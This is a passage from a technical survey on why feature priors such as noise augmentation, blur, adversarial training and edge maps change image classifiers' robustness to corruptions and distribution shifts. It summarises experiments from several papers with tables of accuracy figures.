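| | Noise in a patch | 96.6 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
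| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| | Noise everywhere | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| | Noise in a patch | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Standard | 78.6 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| | Noise everywhere | 78.7 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| | Noise in a patch | 78.7 | 60.4 | 63.4 |

When noise is added only in a patch, the CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-200 lose no accuracy on undamaged images, but the ResNet-50 still loses 0.4 points. Noise everywhere raises the ResNet-50's corruption error on fog from 58.9 with standard training to 59.7, while noise in a patch lowers it to 56.6.

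Lopes and colleagues then examined how the networks use high frequencies. The network trained with noise across the whole image filtered out much of the fine detail in its first layer. The network trained with noise in patches let the detail through its first layer, but its predictions were still less sensitive to high-frequency disturbance than a standard network's. On images containing only high frequencies, the patch-trained network was about as accurate as the standard one, while the network trained with noise everywhere did much worse. The researchers used stronger noise than usual for this comparison to make the differences easier to see.

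The patch-trained network became more robust to high-frequency damage without losing the ability to use high frequencies, which is evidence against a simple version of the popular account. A network's sensitivity to an added pattern can therefore change separately from its reliance on detail already in the image, much as its preference for texture can differ from its reliance on texture.

### Distance to the nearest error

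Noise training may also work by moving a network's errors further from the images it classifies. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this idea to connect random noise with adversarial examples, which are small changes tailored to make a network fail.

For a linear classifier, a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the errors. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image. If μ is below one half, the Euclidean distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

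d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this gives d = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so the noise moves it by about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 in total. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of just 0.1.

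Ford and colleagues found that this linear formula roughly predicts the distance to a neural network's nearest error, even though neural networks are not linear. Noise augmentation and adversarial training increased both that distance and the amount of noise needed to cause errors in 1% of cases. Adversarial robustness and robustness to noise therefore tend to improve together. In Rusak and colleagues' experiments, noise training raised accuracy under a weak l-infinity attack from 18.1% to 28.1%, although the network had never trained on adversarial examples.

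An exception was an adversarially trained network on MNIST, which resisted small attacks better but did no better on noise, because the flat-boundary approximation fit that network poorly.

This account is a version of the smoothness explanation, so it explains gains on noise without identifying which feature family the network uses. It doesn't explain the losses on fog and low contrast, which change an image a lot in a few low-frequency directions. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions and hardly moves the image in any one of them. Training on noise therefore need not help with fog, but the geometry doesn't explain why it would hurt. Ford and colleagues describe the relationship as more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

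### Similarity to the test corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose that a network does well on a corruption if some of its training images looked similar to the corrupted images. Training images can resemble a benchmark's corruptions even when those corruptions are excluded from training. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of an image produces something close to motion blur, even though the training method contains no blur operation.

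To measure similarity, they used the last hidden layer of a network with standard training. Let h(x) be that layer's output for image x. An image operation t then has the position

f(t) = average over images of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

which describes how the operation changes the network's features on average. The distance from a training method to a corruption is the smallest distance between the average position of the corruption and any of 100,000 operations sampled from the training method.

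They used the smallest distance because a few similar training examples can be enough to keep errors low. When they trained on a mix of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise, but the average distance grew steadily as the share of those images fell.

Mintun and colleagues combined nine basic image operations in all 512 possible ways and trained CIFAR-10 networks on each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means that both rank the combinations in the same order. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

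These correlations are consistent with a feature prior. Two operations are close in this space if they disturb the network's features in similar ways, so training on one may teach the network not to depend on the features that the other damages. But weaker correlations remained when Mintun and colleagues adjusted only the statistics in a trained network's normalisation layers, so some of the benefit may not require new features.

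#### A benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions

If similarity matters, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and chose the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They set the severities so that a standard network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They chose the corruptions before looking at how the training methods performed.

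| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new set (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise in a patch | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise in clumps | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |

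Every method keeps some of its benefit on the new corruptions, but training with noise in a patch loses nearly all of it. AugMix, which combines many different operations, keeps more than half. The learned-noise network came from its original developers and had different training settings, so its gains are less exact. Five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent rise in error on the new corruptions, which suggests that these corruptions aren't simply harder.

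Similarity explains the results for stylisation less well. The gain from stylisation falls by two thirds, although stylised images do not obviously resemble any ImageNet-C corruption. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylisation mostly helps with high-frequency corruptions. The new set contains fewer of these, which would explain the fall better than similarity does.

### Evidence that can separate the two explanations

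If noise training works by making a network favour low frequencies, it should help with high-frequency corruptions, even unfamiliar ones, and hurt with low-frequency ones. If it works only because some test corruptions resemble the training noise, it should help with those and have little effect on others.

Some of the new corruptions support the frequency explanation. Brown noise is strongest at low frequencies and forms soft, cloudy patches. Training with noise in a patch raised the error on brown noise from 37.5% to 38.9% on ImageNet and from 27.2% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10. These increases are small, but similarity alone wouldn't predict them. Training with learned noise lowered the error on images with a single added wave from 79.0% to 63.7%, even though grainy images don't look like waves.

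Another new corruption scatters dark pixels over the image. It is far from ImageNet-C in the feature space, but training with noise in a patch reduced the error on it from 42.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10. Mintun and colleagues note that the corruption resembles impulse noise and that their distance measure may have missed this similarity. The improvement may therefore not be evidence of robustness to unfamiliar high-frequency damage.

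Evidence from JPEG compression suggests that the benefit of noise training depends on how similar the test noise is to the training noise. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise. When they added Gaussian noise directly to the test images, noise training improved accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published test files, where compression had slightly altered the noise, it improved accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A network that had learned to ignore fine detail should not lose most of its advantage because of such small changes, so this network seems to have learned to handle one particular kind of noise. Noise training doesn't always have this weakness. In a study by Rusak and colleagues, training with noise at strength 0.5 raised accuracy on the compressed noise images from 29% to 58%.

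Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on Gaussian blur reached 94.5%, compared with 72.7% for standard training, probably because the training images included other kinds of blur. Accuracy on fog was 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for standard training, although there was also less room for improvement.

These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Similarity better explains why the gain varies so much between benchmarks, and frequency better explains why noise training can worsen performance on some corruptions.

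### Blur and other ways to favour low frequencies

Blurring the training images removes fine detail without adding noise, so any gain on noisy images can't come from training on noise. Yin and colleagues blurred every image, in both training and testing, with a low-pass filter in front of the network. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this method and for noise augmentation.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise augmentation | Low-pass filter |
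|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |

The filter produces about a quarter of noise augmentation's gain on shot noise and, on ImageNet, only about a sixth of its gain on Gaussian noise. These fractions may overstate the effect of using different features, because the filter also removes some of the noise from the network's input. Most of the gain from noise augmentation must therefore have another cause, such as exposure to noise during training or greater smoothness.

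The filter works better than noise augmentation on blurred images, but an obvious explanation is that these resemble the training images. The network has trained only on blurred images, and a little more blur changes them less than it would change a sharp photograph. The losses on fog and low contrast are stronger evidence for the frequency explanation. They appear even without noise in training, so a tendency to ignore faint variation, learned from noisy images, can't be their only cause.

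A penalty during training can change which frequencies a network relies on without altering the images. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculate how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each pixel, then use the Fourier transform to divide this sensitivity among the frequencies. To favour low frequencies, they penalise the share of sensitivity in the medium and high bands. Other versions of the penalty favour medium or high frequencies, or spread the sensitivity evenly.

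This design avoids two of the rival explanations. The training images don't come to resemble the test images, and the penalty applies to each frequency band's share of the network's sensitivity, not to the total sensitivity, so it doesn't directly make the network smoother. Krishnamachari and colleagues report that the penalty changes which frequencies a network responds to and can improve accuracy when the mix of frequencies in the data shifts. This supports the view that frequency preferences causally affect robustness, although the best preference should depend on which frequencies the shift affects.

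Training with noise or blur seems to help only modestly with shifts other than corruptions. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, blur and noise each added less than one point to accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and speckle noise helped much less than stylisation on ImageNet-R. A prior against fine detail can discourage a network from using features it needs to recognise drawings, because thin lines contain many high frequencies and blurring weakens them.

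## Adversarial training

Unlike noise augmentation, adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to an input, so it should do more to reduce a network's reliance on features that a small change can reverse. Several experiments suggest that it does. It is harder to show that this reduced reliance is what improves accuracy on shifted data, because adversarial training also makes a network smoother.

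### Finding the worst change

In the linear model, a formula gives the worst change to an input. A deep network has no such formula, so researchers approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original image or from a random point close to it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss.
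3. Move the pixels a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the size limit ε, shrink it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, keeping the network's weights fixed throughout.

Ilyas and colleagues took seven steps of length ε/5 on CIFAR-10, with an l2 limit of ε = 0.5 and brightness values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values alters each value by 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Other studies use an l-infinity limit, often 4/255 or 8/255, which lets every value change by up to that amount.

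Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps per image takes roughly ten times as much computation. PGD can also miss the worst change to an image, and accuracy under attack then overstates the network's robustness. Some researchers therefore also test with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks.

A common variant of adversarial training, TRADES, minimises

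loss on the original image + β · (difference between the predictions for x and x + δ).

The second term of the TRADES loss penalises any change in the prediction without using the correct label, so it rewards smoothness directly, whichever features the network uses. This makes it hard to attribute a gain from TRADES to feature removal alone.

### Datasets made from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the features of an adversarially trained network can make another network robust without adversarial training. They made images that should contain only the features the first network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Any robustness in the new network must come from the images, because the network was never trained against an adversary.

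They built this robust dataset from CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained a network adversarially and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for each training image.
2. For each image, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They altered the starting image over 1,000 steps until its activations approximately matched those of the first image.
4. They gave the result the first image's label.

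Suppose the first image shows a cat and the starting image shows a truck. In the altered truck image, the features the robust network uses match the cat's. The features it doesn't use should still come from the truck image, which was chosen at random and so is unrelated to the label. This is the same idea as replacing feature B with a random draw. It assumes that altering the features the network uses doesn't change the others.

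As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset in the same way from the features of a standard network. The table gives percent accuracy on the original test images, with and without an attack.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on the robust network's features | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
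| Ordinary, on the standard network's features | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The last two networks were trained the same way and differ only in their training images, yet one resists many small attacks and the other almost none, so some of the robustness comes with the features. But training on the robust dataset gives only 56% of the gain that adversarial training gives against the weaker attack, and 31% against the stronger one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to differences between the artificial and real images. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture, so the images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

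#### Images with the wrong label

In the same study, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone can predict the label. They chose a new class for each image, used PGD to find a small change that made a standard network pick that class, and changed the label to match. An image that still looks exactly like a cat might be labelled "dog", so the whole dataset seems mislabelled to a person.

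Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When the new classes were random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their labels. Visible features may have leaked into the changes, but an analysis they cite found that this could explain only a little of the accuracy.

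A stricter version always used the next class in the list, so every cat in CIFAR-10 was labeled a deer. The visible shape of a cat then predicts "deer" perfectly in training but is misleading in the test, so a network that relied only on visible features would misclassify nearly every test photograph. The networks reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet, so they had learned a good deal from the non-robust features even though the visible ones were just as predictive in training.

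These results suggest that adversarial training removes predictive features, because the non-robust features it discourages also help the network classify unaltered images. Losing them would explain the drop in accuracy on those images from 95.3% to 90.8%. This is an inference, however, because neither experiment identified which features the adversarially trained network stopped using.

#### Removal or reweighting

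A theoretical model in the same paper suggests that the features need not disappear. The data come from two Gaussian classes with opposite means, and the classifier estimates the mean and variance of each feature. If a feature has mean ±m and variance v, its average contribution to the score is m²/v. Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against an l2 adversary leaves the estimated mean unchanged but raises the variance. When the features are independent of each other within each class, the new variance is

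v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the adversary becomes stronger.

With 1/λ = 0.01, the variance of the large, noisy feature A from the two-feature model rises only from 0.25 to 0.27, while the variance of the small, clean feature B rises from 0.0004 to 0.012. A's contribution falls from 4 to 3.7 and B's from 25 to 0.8, so the classifier now relies mostly on A. An l2 adversary therefore acts as a feature prior whose strength depends on ε. It reduces the weight of small features without necessarily removing them.

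### Disputes over what the datasets show

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are generally useful. They made robust and non-robust datasets in the same way and trained networks on them without labels. One method, contrastive learning, teaches a network to represent altered versions of one image similarly. Another trains a diffusion model to remove noise. A linear classifier then predicted the labels from what each network had learned. The table gives its accuracy on TinyImageNet as a percentage of the same method's accuracy on ordinary images.

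| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 88.0 | 64.5 |
| Diffusion model | 86.1 | 14.1 |
| Contrastive learning | 77.5 | 7.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for the learning method that produced them. A diffusion model might also fail to learn faint patterns because they hardly affect its error. Either way, the objection matters little for image classifiers trained with labels, which clearly can use these features. But it suggests that giving them up might reduce performance less in other kinds of learning.

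Li and colleagues' objection to the robust dataset is more serious. They found that networks trained on it with standard training had only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit. They argue that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust, and that the network itself is also a source of weakness.

#### Attacks on features and attacks on blind spots

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) explains the low robustness differently. It distinguishes attacks that manipulate features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in a single network. Networks that start from different random weights tend to learn similar features, but their blind spots should differ. Crawford and colleagues therefore trained four more copies of each network and checked whether an attack on the original also changed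 the copies' predictions.

Their score is the distance between the copies' average predictions for the original image and for the attacked one, divided by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changed the image's features about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

To check the score, they repeated the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels, using attacks designed not to fool the copies. Training on these images gave 11.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for normal attacks. Bugs therefore seem to contain almost no information about the classes. But the score depends on the copies learning the same features, so a useful feature that only one network had learned would look like a bug.

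Against a standard network, 64% of the successful attacks with an l-infinity limit of 1/255 had a score below 0.1, but hardly any did at 8/255. Very small attacks therefore often exploit blind spots, while larger ones mostly manipulate features. Manipulating features took an average change of about 3/255 for a standard network and about 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. This is more direct evidence that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that are harder to reverse. Adversarial training also protected against bugs.

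Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. Under attacks of up to 1/255, SAM raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1 fell from 64% to 28%. Yet the features were as easy to manipulate as those of a standard network. Some robustness to small attacks can therefore come from smoothness, without sturdier features.

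Crawford and colleagues then tested a network trained on the robust dataset. It was only 2.0% accurate under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If blind spots had caused the low accuracy, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs, but only about 10% had scores below 0.1. The network was again using non-robust features. When Crawford and colleagues built another dataset from this network's features, the images looked much more like those made from a standard network.

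They suggest that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones. The robust dataset contains the whole combination, but a network trained on it in the ordinary way can still use the non-robust features separately. If this is right, the dataset never fully removed the non-robust features. The poor results under strong attacks therefore don't show that removing them is insufficient, and we can't use the dataset to measure how robust a network without them would be.

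### What changes inside the network

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras et al., 2019) presents adversarial training as a way to choose a feature prior. The choice of which input changes to allow during training determines what the network must ignore. People hardly notice small changes to pixels, so a network that ignores them should use features closer to the ones people use.

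To test this, they altered a source image until a network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a target image. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image often still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it looked like the target. When they limited how far the source could change, the robust network's response stayed far from its response to the target until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Adversarial training therefore affects how the network responds to changes well beyond the size it was trained on.

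Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to activate one unit of the last hidden layer as strongly as possible. This produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, in the robust network and mostly meaningless ones in the standard network.

These experiments support the first claim of the popular account, that the intervention changes which features a network uses. However, much of the evidence is visual, and the networks' ability to represent unfamiliar images doesn't show that they classify shifted data more accurately. A feature that people recognise may also be a misleading cue, such as the water behind a bird.

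#### More features than dimensions

Another possible explanation for networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples is how they store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features as directions at right angles to each other. It can store more if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Overlapping features rarely interfere much when most of them are absent from any one image, but an adversary can activate many of them together so that they do.

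Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, spread so evenly that any two overlap by about 0.2. If an adversary changes 99 of them by 0.01 each, always in the harmful direction, the reading of the remaining feature shifts by 99 × 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2, which is twenty times as large as each individual change.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features interfered with each other twice as much in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one.

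The amount of superposition doesn't fully explain how robust a network is, though. Networks that stored features in opposite pairs were unusually hard to attack, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows all the features they store. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with l2 perturbation limits from 0 to 5. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few active units out of many. The reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but a layer could be easier to reconstruct because it stores fewer features or because it stores the same ones with less overlap. They also had no way to change superposition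 in these networks, so they could not test whether it causes vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

The distinction matters for the popular account because, if adversarial training only reorganized how a network stores its features, robustness could increase without the network losing any predictive features.

#### Which features the small networks drop

Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network and counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at four levels of rarity, in which each feature was absent from 78% to 90% of the examples. Elimadi left out the extreme levels, where both types of training dropped most features or kept all of them.

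In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6, labelling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, labelling them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100 features, so the adversary must be why the adversarially trained network dropped the 70.

The exact match is less surprising given that amplitude alone determined which features counted as non-robust. The attack's norm could be up to a tenth of the average input's norm. When features are absent from 80% of examples, that limit is about 1.3, and the small features never exceed 0.2, so the adversary could overwhelm any of them. The experiment extends the threshold from the linear model to a network with nonlinear units. But the network only reconstructs its input, so the small features don't predict a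 label, and losing them doesn't reduce classification accuracy.

Elimadi also reports that the features the networks dropped interfered with other features more than the retained ones did. This result is hard to interpret because the paper's formula for interference compares hidden units, not features.

### Accuracy when the data change

Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks classify shifted images. Yin and colleagues found that it helped on average with corrupted CIFAR-10 images but hurt on those with added fog. On ImageNet-R, it led to more errors.

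Part of the disagreement may come from perturbation size. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) found that adversarial training works well against corruptions if the perturbation limit is right for that purpose. A larger limit isn't always better, since in the linear model it makes adversarial training discard larger features too.

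The features that remain can also be useful for new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reported in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard networks on ImageNet but often more accurate after further training on other image datasets. This is only weak evidence of how well they would handle a shift without further training, which lets a network adapt to the new data.

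#### Medical images with corruptions

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, compared three networks on each of five medical classification tasks. One had standard training, one had adversarial training with TRADES and an l-infinity limit of 4/255, and one learned only from non-robust features. They repeated the experiment for the last network with randomly chosen wrong labels. They tested all three on ordinary images and images with corruptions such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and altered contrast.

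The table shows results for tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST). Accuracy, in percent, is averaged over the classes, so every class counts equally.

| Task | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55 | 24.89 | 63.66 |
| | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 | 30.30 |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90 | 27.72 | 55.18 |
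| | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 | 11.70 |

Adversarial training narrows the gap and also raises accuracy on the corrupted images. This is a clearer gain than on ImageNet-R, where it only narrowed the gap. However, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 12 points in these two tasks.

The networks trained only on non-robust features help to explain the gain. On ordinary images, their accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes. Non-robust features therefore predict the label in medical images too. On corrupted images, accuracy fell to slightly above chance in most tasks. Non-robust features are defined by their vulnerability to an adversary, but this result shows that ordinary damage to an image can also destroy them.

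PneumoniaMNIST was the only task in which the network trained on non-robust features still did well on corrupted images, and the only one in which adversarial training didn't give the best accuracy on them. Discouraging non-robust features thus helped only where corruption destroyed them, as expected if their destruction is the reason adversarial training improves accuracy.

The evidence has weaknesses, however. A single exception among five tasks could be a coincidence. The networks trained on non-robust features were less accurate to begin with and were trained on altered images, which may explain why they performed badly under corruption. TRADES also rewards smoothness, which could protect against noise and other small changes whatever features the network uses. Comparing these networks with ones trained with SAM or noise augmentation would help distinguish these explanations.

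Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation might shrink the difference between standard and adversarial training. They tested only artificial corruptions on small images, not natural shifts such as images from another hospital.

#### Bird recordings from the field

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) studies a natural shift. The networks trained on recordings that usually feature a single bird. The test recordings came from microphones left in the field, which picked up background noise and several species at once. The networks classified spectrograms, which show the strength of each pitch over time. The main score measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a given species above those that don't, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1.

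Heinrich and colleagues compared five perturbation sizes on recordings from one site and then used a single size, 0.1, for seven other sets of field recordings. With adversarial training, the average score on these seven rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned examples. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on a particularly noisy set with many overlapping calls. On the easiest set, AudioProtoPNet's score stayed at 0.68.

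Gains tended to be larger where the recordings differed more from the training data. The rank correlation was 0.43 for standard attacks, which raise the loss, and 0.75 for a version that instead changes the network's internal representation as much as possible. With only seven sets of recordings, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The study gives less support to the idea that the gain comes from removing non-robust features. When Heinrich and colleagues attacked the networks with loss-raising perturbations of 0.05, half the size used in training, the networks lost nearly all their performance regardless of how they had been trained. Small changes could evidently still reverse the features the networks relied on. One likely reason is that training used a single-step attack, while the test used ten steps.

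Besides changing the inputs, the training method combined TRADES with adversarial changes to the network's weights, which flatten the loss much as SAM does. It also made random changes to the weights while computing each attack. The comparison networks had none of these additions, so any of them could explain the better scores in the field.

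## Training data with a misleading cue

When researchers plant a misleading cue in the training data, they know which feature a network should ignore and can check whether a feature prior suppresses it. In the two-feature model, the same training helped or hurt depending on which feature's relationship to the label reversed after training. Results were similarly mixed in experiments on trained networks, where edge maps protected against a misleading colour but adversarial training often increased reliance on misleading backgrounds.

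### A tint for every class

Jain and colleagues used STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a different colour for each class and added it to every pixel of that class's images in the labelled training set of 1,000, so that all the cats, for example, might look slightly green. A network could learn to classify every training image by its tint, but this would be useless on the test images, which had no tint.

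The experiment compared four networks. One had standard training, and another could use evidence only from patches of 20 × 20 pixels, which favours texture and colour. The other two were trained and tested on edge maps instead of photographs. One used the Canny method, which produces plain outlines, and the other used the Sobel method, which produces softer edges that keep some texture. Both methods first convert the image to greyscale, which removes most of the tint.

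The table gives percent accuracy on the same ordinary test images after training with and without the tint.

| Network | Trained without tint | Trained with tint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.73 | 13.99 |
| Patch-limited | 52.04 | 13.10 |
| Canny edge maps | 56.29 | 55.95 |
| Sobel edge maps | 55.49 | 55.11 |

The tint lowers the accuracy of the standard and patch-limited networks by about 39 percentage points each, to barely above the 10% expected from guessing. It lowers the accuracy of the edge-map networks by less than half a point.

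This is strong evidence for the popular account. The standard and edge-map networks have the same architecture and similar accuracy without the tint, and the edge maps don't add variety or train the network on unusual images. The best explanation for the difference is that the cue was missing from the edge-map networks' input. But the filter removes colour before the image reaches the network, whereas stylisation and adversarial training have to train the network to ignore information that is still in its input. Jain and colleagues also knew that the cue was a colour when they chose the prior.

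### Hair colour and gender

The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task was to predict gender, and the labelled training set had 500 blond women and 500 men who were not blond. Hair colour therefore predicted the label perfectly in training. In the test set, nearly half of the photographs showed women who were not blond, and a classifier that used only hair colour would be 50.18% accurate.

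The standard network reached 67.07% and the patch-limited one 69.35%, so both had learned something besides hair colour. The edge-map networks did better, with 80.90% for Canny and 82.94% for Sobel.

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA but reversed the roles, so their networks had to predict hair colour and gender was the misleading cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. A ResNet-50 with standard training was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. Edge maps would probably be a poor choice for this task, because they discard much of the hair colour but keep facial features that indicate gender. Whether a prior against colour helps on CelebA therefore depends on what the network has to predict.

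### Networks that label images for each other

Jain and colleagues also studied whether networks with different priors can correct each other. They used extra unlabeled images in which the cue did not predict the class. These were 3,500 untinted photographs from STL-10, and 4,000 faces from CelebA with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women.

In self-training, a network labels such images itself and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. This did little to help the patch-limited network on tinted STL-10, and it lowered that network's accuracy on CelebA. Jain and colleagues explain that a network relying on hair colour labels a blond man as a woman, and that training on such mistakes suppresses every feature except hair colour.

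In co-training, two networks share their labels:

1. Each network trains on the labelled images.
2. Both networks label the unlabelled images.
3. For each class, the networks take turns adding the image they are most confident about to a shared pool. An image can enter the pool twice, even with two different labels.
4. Both networks continue training on the labelled images and the pool.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with a larger pool each time, until it covers all the unlabelled images.
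6. A new standard network trains from scratch on the labelled images and the final pool.

The table gives percent accuracy for the patch-limited and Canny networks. The ensemble combines the predictions of the two self-trained networks without training them together.

| Network | Tinted STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-limited, labelled images only | 13.10 | 69.35 |
| Patch-limited, self-training | 13.53 | 64.89 |
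| Patch-limited, co-training | 55.33 | 91.44 |
| Canny, self-training | 57.31 | 85.73 |
| Canny, co-training | 57.74 | 89.64 |
| Ensemble after self-training | 48.30 | 84.06 |
| New standard network after co-training | 57.85 | 91.99 |

The ensemble did worse than the Canny network alone because the patch-limited network contributed so many wrong answers. Co-training instead raised the patch-limited network's accuracy on tinted STL-10 from 13.53% to 55.33%. The gain came from the Canny network's labels, since self-training used the same unlabelled photographs without them. Those photographs have no tint, so the patch-limited network could match the labels only by learning other local patterns. After co-training, its input still included colour, but its predictions no longer depended on the tint.

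On CelebA, the Canny network also gained about four points from co-training, evidently because the patch-limited network had learned something useful about faces that edge maps don't show. On tinted STL-10, the patch-limited network had learned little except the tint, so co-training with it could help the Canny network very little.

The gains on CelebA come mainly from faces whose hair colour is misleading. Jain and colleagues trained new standard networks on the labels each method produced. Accuracy on non-blond women was 35% with labels from the self-trained patch-limited network, 77% with labels from the self-trained Canny network and 87% with labels from co-training. On blond women and non-blond men, whose hair colour matches the training pattern, accuracy was between 94% and 98% in all three cases.

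Co-training works this well only if the cue is absent from the unlabelled data, or at least fails in many of the images. Jain and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with unlabelled faces that included only blond women and non-blond men. The patch-limited network then reached 76.52% instead of 91.44%. It still improved, because the Canny network's mistakes on these faces were not correlated with hair colour. But the new standard network reached only 78.53%, below the 80.90% that the Canny network reached when trained on labelled images alone.

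### Why a prior can increase the use of a cue

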